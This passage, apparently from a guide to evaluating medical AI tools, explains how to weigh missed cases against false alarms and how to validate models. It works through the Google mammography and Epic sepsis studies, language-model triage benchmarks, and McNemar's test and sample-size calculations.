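One way to set a cost ratio is to measure the harm of each error. For missed cases, the closest evidence comes from studies of delayed treatment. Three reviews from 2025 pooled such studies in cancer. After a 12-week delay, *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* found a 39% higher death rate in breast cancer, and *Treatment delay significantly increases mortality in colorectal cancer* found a 47% higher rate in bowel cancer. For lung cancer, *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* found a difference of only 1%, which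 chance could explain.

Missing a lung cancer may still be harmful. If doctors treat the most advanced cancers first, the patients who wait are the healthier ones, which would hide the harm of waiting. The bowel cancer figure may instead overstate that harm. Deaths from the cancer itself did not clearly increase, so frail patients may have both waited longer and died of other causes. All three reviews also concern people who already had a diagnosis, whereas a missed cancer may go untreated for a year or more.

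In sepsis, the harm of delay appears within hours. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) cites research on septic shock, the most dangerous stage, in which each hour of delay was associated with a 3.6–9.9% increase in mortality.

The effectiveness of treatment matters as much as the danger of the disease. In an example from the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. It is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would fall to 5% and the cost ratio would rise from 9 to 19, even though people considered heart attacks no more serious than before.

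Health economists compare different harms in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health as less. If patients lose an average of 2 such years from a missed case and 0.01 from a false alarm, a missed case is 200 times as harmful. This ratio is hard to estimate because the harm of a false alarm is small and hard to measure. If it were 0.02 years instead of 0.01, the ratio would fall to 100. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares accuracy with cost-effectiveness in screening for diabetic eye disease.

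#### Asking clinicians

Researchers can instead ask doctors how many unnecessary procedures they would accept to find one case. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) describe how a urologist might answer. The urologist would do at most 10 prostate biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which means accepting 9 unnecessary biopsies and a risk threshold of 10%. The urologist argues that nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the procedure causes an infection in about 4% of men, and that few patients would refuse one at a risk above 20%.

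Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing advanced surgery for ovarian tumours. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each justified one, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

Doctors who treat chest pain usually set a limit on the share of patients sent home who turn out to have a serious heart problem. Most emergency doctors want it below 1%. If 1% is the highest risk they would accept for any one patient, they are treating a missed case as at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis that allowed for the harm of further testing and found that 2% might be acceptable, which lowers the ratio to 49. These ratios are rough because the limit is an average across patients whose individual risks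 vary.

In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, family doctors gave answers that are hard to reconcile. They wanted to miss only 0.1–1.0% of cases of acute coronary syndrome, in which the heart suddenly gets too little blood, and to make no more than 25–50 unnecessary referrals per case. A limit of 0.1% would imply that a missed case is about 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary referral if they applied it to each patient sent home, but a cap of 50 referrals per case implies that it is 50 times as bad.

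The 1% limit is still in use, and it can make a tool look safer than its false negative rate does. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* (2026) tested four risk scores calculated from patients' own answers. The scores missed 3–9% of the people who went on to have a serious heart problem. Yet for two of the four, fewer than 1% of the patients classed as low risk went on to have one.

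#### Asking patients and the public

Patients generally accept far more false alarms than healthcare professionals. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 professionals in Britain to choose between two scans for bowel cancer. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and the enhanced one found 95%, which meant one more cancer found for every 5,000 people screened. The study varied the number of false alarms from the enhanced scan to find when each person would stop choosing it. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for the extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer.

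Each false alarm led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and participants knew that 1 in 500 colonoscopies tears the bowel. A patient who accepts 4,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found therefore also accepts eight or nine torn bowels. If colonoscopy missed nothing, people who really held this ratio should, by the expected-cost formula, skip the standard scan and have a colonoscopy straight away. About a third of those who at first accepted any number of false alarms changed their minds when reminded of the harms, so the figure is probably not a settled preference.

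The prevalence stated in the question also affects the ratio. Patients accepted 4,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found, but only 22 for each extra polyp, a growth that may become cancerous. Professionals accepted 6 for each extra polyp. The falls in specificity that patients accepted were much closer, at 85 percentage points for cancer and 55 for polyps. Most of the gap between the patients' ratios comes from the prevalence in the scenarios, which was 0.2% for cancer and 25% for polyps. Some participants may have reacted to the percentages and not to the number of people affected.

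Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, found a much lower ratio among 1,018 UK adults, who chose between screening programmes with different numbers of deaths, missed cancers and false alarms. One more missed cancer deterred them about as much as 11 more false alarms. However, deaths were a separate item in the choice, and one more death counted as much as over 100 more false alarms. The ratio of 11 therefore excludes much of the harm of a missed cancer. About two-thirds of participants belonged to a group that would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths, so they were hardly weighing one error against the other.

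Surveys on mammography are hard to compare with these because their questions are about lives saved. In one US survey, 63% of women accepted 500 or more false alarms per life saved and 37% accepted 10,000 or more, according to *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian task force on preventive care.

#### How far the figures disagree

Some ratios for weighing missed cases against false alarms come from the organisers of software contests. The organisers of a 2015 contest on heart-monitor alarms counted a missed true alarm as 5 errors, and *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) still uses that score. Reyna and colleagues ran a contest for programs that predict sepsis every hour. Programs lost up to 2 points for a late or missed warning and 0.05 for a false alarm, according to *Early prediction of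 onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024), a ratio of up to 40 to 1. The organisers meant these values to reflect clinical practice broadly and said that hospitals could substitute their own.

| Decision | Who set the ratio | False alarms per missed case | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour | Clinicians in several countries | 1.5 to 19 | 40% to 5% |
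| Prostate biopsy | A urologist | 4 to 19 | 20% to 5% |
| Responding to a heart-monitor alarm | Contest organisers | 5 | 17% |
| Colonoscopy for a possible polyp | Professionals; patients | 6; 22 | 14%; 4% |
| Responding to a sepsis warning | Contest organisers | Up to 40 | 2.4% |
| Keeping a patient with chest pain for tests | A published analysis; emergency doctors | 49; at least 99 | 2%; at most 1% |
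| Colonoscopy for possible bowel cancer | Professionals; patients | 1,250; 4,250 | 0.08%; 0.02% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, since an unnecessary operation is worse than an unnecessary visit to a bedside. But clinicians' ratios differ by a factor of 13 for the same ovarian surgery, and patients' and professionals' ratios differ by a factor of more than 3 for the same scan. In the invented example, the best option is clinicians alone or assessing nobody across the urologist's whole range, combined judgement at the sepsis ratio, and flagging everyone at both bowel cancer ratios. If a study reports the result for only one cost ratio, its conclusion may therefore depend as much on its authors' values as on the tool's performance.

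### Should missed cases dominate a safety assessment?

The main argument for giving priority to missed cases is that they are harder to put right. Further tests usually reveal a false alarm, but a missed cancer that spreads may no longer be curable. A mistaken all-clear can also lead people to dismiss symptoms that would otherwise have sent them to a doctor. Dennison and colleagues told their participants about this danger, known as false reassurance.

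How serious a machine's miss is depends on whether a clinician also examines the patient. If the machine clears patients whom no clinician will see, a missed case stays undetected until the disease causes symptoms or the next screen is due. If a clinician examines every patient, the clinician may still find what the machine missed.

A tool that flagged every patient would have a false negative rate of zero, and a developer can reduce that rate by lowering the threshold for flagging if buyers judge the tool only on missed cases. Any safety assessment has to count false alarms too, or it will favour the least selective tool.

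Flagging everyone is occasionally the right policy. Vickers and colleagues (2016) consider 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. A new test would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss 3 of the cancers. If a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, giving all 100 men a biopsy has a slightly higher net benefit, 16.7% against 16.4%. With a treatment threshold above about 11%, the new test is better. Flagging everyone does well here because a quarter of the men have the disease, a far higher share than in the general population.

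False alarms can also do lasting harm. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* reports that in Europe, about 20% of women screened every two years from age 50 to 69 get at least one false alarm, and 3% have a biopsy because of one. In UK data from that review, 2.3% of women with a false alarm had surgery to remove a lump. The evidence on distress is mixed. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes European studies in which women were still affected three years later, and a US study in which their anxiety had gone within a year.

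A lower threshold also leads to more overdiagnosis, which the expected-cost formula leaves out entirely because an overdiagnosed patient counts as a true positive.

### How false alarms lead to missed cases

False alarms can also cause misses later, for example by discouraging patients from returning. A false-positive mammogram can reduce attendance at later screening by 37%, according to *The WISDOM Study*, a 2017 article. In the running example, combined judgement raises 99 more false alarms than clinicians alone. If all those patients would otherwise have returned, about 37 fewer people come to the next screen. At 1% prevalence, that means about 0.3 fewer detected cases, compared with the 5 gained, which is too small a loss to change the ranking here.

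Alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to alerts because so many are unhelpful, could matter more. Suppose nurses on a ward examine only patients the machine flags. It flags 90 of 100 sick patients and 990 healthy ones, and the nurses act on 90% of alerts, so they find 81 sick patients. The hospital then lowers the threshold, and the machine flags 95 sick patients and 1,980 healthy ones. If the nurses now act on only 80% of alerts, they find 76 sick patients. The machine's false negative rate has halved, from 10% to 5%, but the number of sick patients missed on the ward has risen from 19 to 24.

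These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that staff ignore alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored some alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and in some hospitals they switched alarms off. In a survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of doctors admitted dismissing alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful.

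It is less clear how much harm this does. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than those who received fewer than 10, according to a study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. But that study surveyed nurses only once and relied partly on their own reports, so it can't show that the alerts were the cause. An override may also be correct. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages and known exceptions among the good reasons to override an alert.

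The doctors' survey also included a test of the remedy, in which the hospital removed about 13,000 less important alerts a month. Prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests that the removed alerts had prevented few errors. The result doesn't show that doctors then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

The expected-cost formula doesn't account for alert fatigue, because it gives the hundredth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first. A hospital can't correct for this by changing the cost ratio. It has to measure how many sick patients clinicians find when they receive the number of alerts they get in practice.

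### When the false negative rate is enough

If one way of deciding misses fewer cases than another and raises no more false alarms, it is better however the two errors are weighted, and the false negative rate can be enough to choose between them. If it raises more false alarms, the false negative rate should take priority only when the benefit of each miss prevented outweighs the harm of the false alarms added. This is most likely when the disease is fairly common among the patients assessed, treatment works but only if it starts early, and a false alarm leads to a quick and harmless check. Emergency treatment of sepsis often meets the second condition, but an alert system would lose much of its benefit if nurses had learned to ignore it.

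The argument is weaker for a slow-growing disease. In the urologist's example, most prostate cancers remain curable if the biopsy is delayed, and the biopsy is painful and can cause infection. The argument is weaker still in general screening, where so few people have the disease that a small fall in specificity affects far more people than a large rise in sensitivity. A programme may still accept those false alarms, but it should justify them by stating how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm.

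## Testing the machine alone

Testing the machine alone puts nobody at risk, because researchers can run it on patients whose outcomes they already know. But the result is useful only if it also holds for future patients.

### How the test works

Researchers first freeze the model so that it stops learning and every result comes from one recorded version. They also make sure that the test includes no patients whose data were used to train the model. Kelly and colleagues, for example, tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography program and replaced any woman whose images Google had already used to train or test it.

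Researchers next fix the threshold using a separate group of patients. If they tried many thresholds on the test patients and reported the best one, part of its success would be luck. For each screening service, Kelly and colleagues used earlier images from other women to choose the threshold that found the most cancers without causing more recalls than the service could tolerate.

Researchers then run the frozen model on patients from places not involved in its development, which is called external validation. A model can learn patterns that hold only where its developer worked, such as the look of images from one make of scanner. A distribution shift is a difference between new patients or their data and those the model learned from. Two of the five services in the mammography study had already supplied images for training or tuning, so the test at those two covered new women but not a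 new place.

The last step is to compare the machine's errors with those of the clinicians who decided about the same patients. This requires a reference standard that doesn't just repeat the clinicians' opinion. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Greece, and took the doctors' urgency ratings as the truth. The best models agreed with the doctors on 61.7% of patients. But if a model correctly flagged an emergency that the doctors had missed, the comparison counted that as the model's error.

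### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a machine's sensitivity, on the vertical axis, against its false positive rate (one minus specificity), on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. At the highest threshold the machine flags nobody, which puts it in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs to the top right corner, where the machine flags everyone. A clinician who decides yes or no appears as a single point. If that point lies below the curve, the machine could be set to a threshold that finds more cases than the clinician without raising more false alarms.

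The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the graph to one number, the chance that a sick patient scores higher than a healthy one. A perfect machine has an AUC of 1. Schubert and colleagues used this measure for heart recordings.

The AUC is convenient for comparing programs because nobody has to choose a threshold. For the same reason, it can't show how many patients a program will miss. Suppose a machine with an AUC of 0.90 assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. The hospital could choose any of these thresholds:

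| Specificity | False alarms | Missed cases (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,980 | 17 |
| 90% | 990 | 30 |
| 95% | 495 | 43 |
| 99% | 99 | 70 |

A machine with an AUC of 0.90 could miss 70% of a hospital's sick patients if the hospital wanted very few false alarms. The AUC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. A breast screening programme that recalls 5% of women doesn't need to know how the machine performs when it flags half of them, but that performance counts towards the AUC too. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, therefore recommends also measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value at clinically relevant alert thresholds.

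### Google's program in British breast screening

Kelly and colleagues ran the program on mammograms from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five National Health Service screening services. Most of the mammograms dated from 2015 and 2016. The researchers counted every breast cancer diagnosed within 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screen, and found 2,001.

Two people had originally read each mammogram. The main comparison was with the first of them, since at four of the five services the second reader could see the first one's opinion. The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

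| | First reader | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Cancers found (of 2,001) | about 874 | about 1,082 |
| Missed cancers | about 1,127 | about 919 |
| False alarms | about 5,500 | about 6,500 |

The machine found about 208 more cancers and raised about 1,000 more false alarms. It was therefore the better reader if missing one cancer is worse than raising about five false alarms. Its specificity was lower, but by no more than the five percentage points the researchers had agreed in advance to accept.

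The 54.1% and the 91.3% mentioned earlier, for cancers found by screening, come from the same program at the same thresholds. Only the list of cancers differs:

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Flagged by the machine | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 336 | 84 | 25.0% |
| At the next screen | 789 | about 198 | 25.1% |
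| All | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

The machine's 91.3% sensitivity isn't evidence that it is better than the screening service, because the service's sensitivity on the cancers it found is 100% by definition. The machine's 54.1% can be fairly compared with the first reader's 43.7%, because both come from the same list.

The machine flagged 25% of interval cancers, but this figure may overstate how many it would have helped to diagnose. The machine marks suspicious areas. In the flagged interval cancers, it marked the correct breast in 88% of cases but the tumour itself in only 58%. If the mark was in the wrong place, further tests might have found nothing.

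The overall figures also combine two groups of women with different results. Among women attending for the first time, the machine recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%. The machine also found slightly more cancers in this group, though that difference could be due to chance. Among women who had attended before, the machine found more cancers but also recalled more women. One likely reason is that readers can compare a returning woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, while the machine uses only the current images.

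Kelly and colleagues found no consistent pattern of worse performance by age, ethnicity or deprivation, but some groups had too few cancers for a firm answer. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, 21 had cancer, and the machine detected one fewer case than the first reader, which lowered its sensitivity by 4.8 percentage points relative to the reader's. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the machine's sensitivity was 7 points higher, but the margin of error was from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each group.

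### A new threshold after two weeks

A tool that does well on old cases may do worse on new ones, so Kelly and colleagues also tested the program by silent running, in which it processes new patients' images without influencing their care. Between November 2023 and February 2024, it read mammograms from 9,266 women at 12 London sites belonging to two of the screening services.

The researchers had set the thresholds using images from around 2016, and the machine flagged far more women than they expected. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. After about two weeks they raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the machine's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. It fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, but only to 10% at the second, where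 the first reader recalled 4.7%.

The AUC did not reveal this problem. It was 0.98 both on the old images and in silent running, counting only cancers found soon after the screen. The program still ranked the women well, but the old thresholds no longer suited their scores. Newer X-ray equipment may partly explain this. In the earlier test, the program recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one from the same manufacturer.

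The shift here caused false alarms, which the researchers could see from the recall rate. A shift in the other direction would have caused missed cancers, and the low recall rate might have looked like good specificity. The recall rate could not show how many cancers the machine would miss at the new thresholds. Silent running included only 73 women with cancer and three months of follow-up, which is too little to measure interval cancers. Silent running also can't show how readers would respond to the machine's output. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study of that question.

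### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can also show that a tool already in wide use misses most cases. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released its sepsis model in 2018. It had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

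Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). At standard alert thresholds, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments. The model therefore missed two out of three patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alerts were false. Hospital Pharmacy Europe mistook the AUC for sensitivity and reported that the model identified 63% of cases, almost twice the true figure.

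Part of the gap between the company's results and Michigan's came from the reference standard. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called this imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based partly on that order may add little.

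Other hospitals had similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 across more than 920,000 cases. But AUCs at individual sites ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to data from their own past patients. It is clearly better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

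To compare the four health systems, the researchers found the threshold score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the model would have missed more than 40% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Even with a threshold chosen for each system, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

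The 60% figure also leaves out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. If they count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without help, but the model gave no usable warning.

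Clinicians were receiving the new model's alerts, so this was not a silent test. An alert can lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Patients with untreated sepsis did not count as cases. Both problems could make the measured sensitivity too high.

In August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

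### When the machine writes advice

A language model may write a whole plan for a patient, with tests, drugs and follow-up, instead of flagging or clearing a single condition. The equivalent of a missed case is then something the patient needs that the plan leaves out. To count these omissions, researchers must first decide what a complete plan contains.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A good plan should include any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out is an omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating. Another language model compares each plan with the list of actions,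 and it agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another.

The results, updated with tests from May and June 2026, cover 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of plans could have caused severe harm. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system did better than giving no advice.

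These figures describe the harm that could follow if someone treated the plan as complete. The grading is strict and often counts a step as omitted when the plan only implies it. A doctor might take that step anyway. The benchmark's main score also penalises inappropriate recommendations, so a model can't do well by recommending everything. The wording of the request also affects the result. When the researchers asked for a complete answer, general-purpose models scored better and the clinical tools scored worse.

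#### Tests of urgency

Researchers can also test a language model by asking it how urgently a patient needs care. A missed case is then an answer that is not urgent enough, called under-triage. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department.

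The 64 responses came from only four written cases, each presented in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Two cases described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate for emergencies in general.

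The form of the answer also affects the measured rate of under-triage. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, triaged the same four cases. Under-triage was 17% with the original instructions, which required the models to choose one of four letters. It rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with one letter.

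Many of the free answers were more cautious than their scores suggest. For one ketoacidosis case, the models typically advised the patient to test for ketones (acids in the blood) immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the level was high or they couldn't test. The graders often scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. However, the models wrote new answers for each format, so the advice itself may also have differed between formats. In every format, the models made many errors on the asthma case without test results, but a doctor who reviewed some of the answers did not agree that the patient needed to go to the emergency department.

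Newer models still differ in how often they under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% of its 50 and Grok 4.1 in 22% of its 50.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six models 50 written cases, half of them emergencies, three times each on 15 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models recognised every emergency each time, while Kimi 3.0 did so in 99% of its responses to emergency cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 93%. A language model can give different answers to the same case even when the model hasn't changed. Claude Opus 4.8 under-triaged 5 of its 75 responses to emergency cases.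 These errors came from 3 of the 25 cases, which it recognised as emergencies in its other four responses to them.

Specialists judged 28 of the six models' 900 responses dangerous, for example because they could delay care or encourage unsafe self-treatment. Only 6 responses under-triaged an emergency, so a false negative rate based on urgency alone would leave out at least 22 of the dangerous ones.

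## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose clinicians judge the records of 200 sick patients twice, once unaided and once with a machine's output. They miss 40 patients unaided and 30 with the machine, so their false negative rate falls from 20% to 15%. The numbers would differ for another 200 patients, even with the same clinicians and machine, so researchers need to know how easily chance alone could produce a gap of 10 patients.

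Researchers start from a null hypothesis, in this case that the machine makes no difference to the share of sick patients clinicians miss. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean the machine has a 95% chance of being useful.

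A confidence interval gives more information, because it is a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the example, the interval for the fall in the false negative rate runs from almost 0 to about 10 percentage points, so the machine might prevent hardly any misses or as many as half of them.

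The false negative rate is the share of sick patients whose disease is missed, so only the sick patients in a study count towards it. In the running example of 10,000 patients, the clinicians' specificity of 95% is based on 9,900 healthy people and is accurate to within half a percentage point. Their false negative rate of 20% is based on only 100 sick people, so its confidence interval is wider, from about 12% to 28%.

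Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give the example of a program that looks for fractures on X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need about 138 people with fractures. To include that many, they would need 692 patients in total if 20% have a fracture, or nearly 14,000 if only 1% do.

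### McNemar's test

Since the clinicians in the example judged every patient both ways, researchers can sort the 200 patients by both results:

| | Found with the machine | Missed with the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found unaided | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Missed unaided | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The clinicians found 152 cases both with and without the machine and missed 22 both times, so the machine made no difference for these 174 patients. The other 26 are discordant cases, of which the clinicians found 18 only with the machine and 8 only without it.

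McNemar's test uses only the discordant cases. If the machine makes no difference, each discordant case is equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the chance that 26 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8. A quick approximation divides the difference between the two numbers by the square root of their sum:

z = (18 − 8)/√(18 + 8) = 1.96

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.0499, which is just significant. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.076, which is not significant. Both versions use the same data, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could choose the conclusion.

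Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the same problem in published data. In a study of 21 children, the number with oversensitive airways rose from 2 before a stem cell transplant to 8 afterwards. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070. The tests can disagree in larger studies too. For 161 patients with a blood cancer, they give p-values of 0.033 and 0.053.

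Fagerland and colleagues then compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios where the null hypothesis was true, so every significant result was a mistake. With a 5% threshold, this should happen at most 5% of the time. The approximate test slightly exceeded that limit in 29% of the scenarios, with an error rate of 5.4% at most. The exact test's error rate never went above 3.7%, so it is stricter than necessary and will fail to detect some real differences. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios. In the invented example, it gives a p-value of 0.052.

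P-values of 0.050 and 0.052 are practically the same evidence, although one counts as significant and the other doesn't. Sánchez reports that an interim analysis of the MASAI breast screening trial had a p-value of 0.052 for a higher cancer detection rate with the machine. Researchers can't avoid borderline results, but they can state in advance which statistical test they will use, and publish the confidence interval and the number of discordant cases.

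The number of discordant cases matters because the same fall from 40 misses to 30 can be strong or weak evidence:

| Found only with the machine | Found only without it | Approximate p-value | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the clinicians used the machine's help to find ten patients they had missed unaided, and they missed none they had found unaided. In the last row, they missed 20 patients they had found unaided. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the two totals. If the 40 and the 30 misses came from two separate groups of 200 patients, McNemar's test would not apply, and the usual test for separate groups would give a p-value of 0.19.

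McNemar's test assumes that cases are independent. This is doubtful when the same few clinicians judge all of them, because one clinician's habits can affect many cases. Kelly and colleagues used an extended version of the test that groups mammograms by reader.

Many developers of medical imaging programs don't test whether an improvement could be due to chance. Christodoulou and colleagues examined the papers at a leading 2023 conference that proposed programs for classifying medical images, for example as diseased or healthy. More than 80% claimed that the new program was better than earlier ones, but only 13% had tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical improvement in accuracy was one percentage point and the typical test set had 500 images, which amounts to about five more images classified correctly.

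Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that in 86% of these papers, there was a more than 5% probability that the winning program was no better than the runner-up. They had to estimate how often two programs are right about the same images, because the papers seldom report it, but their conclusion held across a range of assumptions. They calculated that researchers would need at least eight times as many images to support a claim of a one-point improvement.

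### How many sick patients a study needs

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%. If the machine in the example really lowers the false negative rate from 20% to 15%, and the two ways of deciding disagree on 13% of sick patients, a study of 200 sick patients has a power of only about 50%, so about half of such studies would fail to detect the benefit. Monti and colleagues point out that too small a study may expose patients to risk without answering the question, while too large a study exposes more patients than necessary.

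When two separate groups of patients take part, a simple formula gives the number of sick patients needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected false negative rates without and with the machine. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84. Dividing n by the prevalence gives the number of patients to recruit.

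| False negative rate without and with the machine | Sick patients per group | All patients per group at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 197 | 19,700 |
| 20% and 15% | 903 | 90,300 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,316 | 231,600 |

In both the first and last rows, the machine halves the number of misses. Showing this takes almost 12 times as many patients when misses are rare to begin with, so the better the clinicians already are, the harder it is to prove that a machine makes them safer or less safe.

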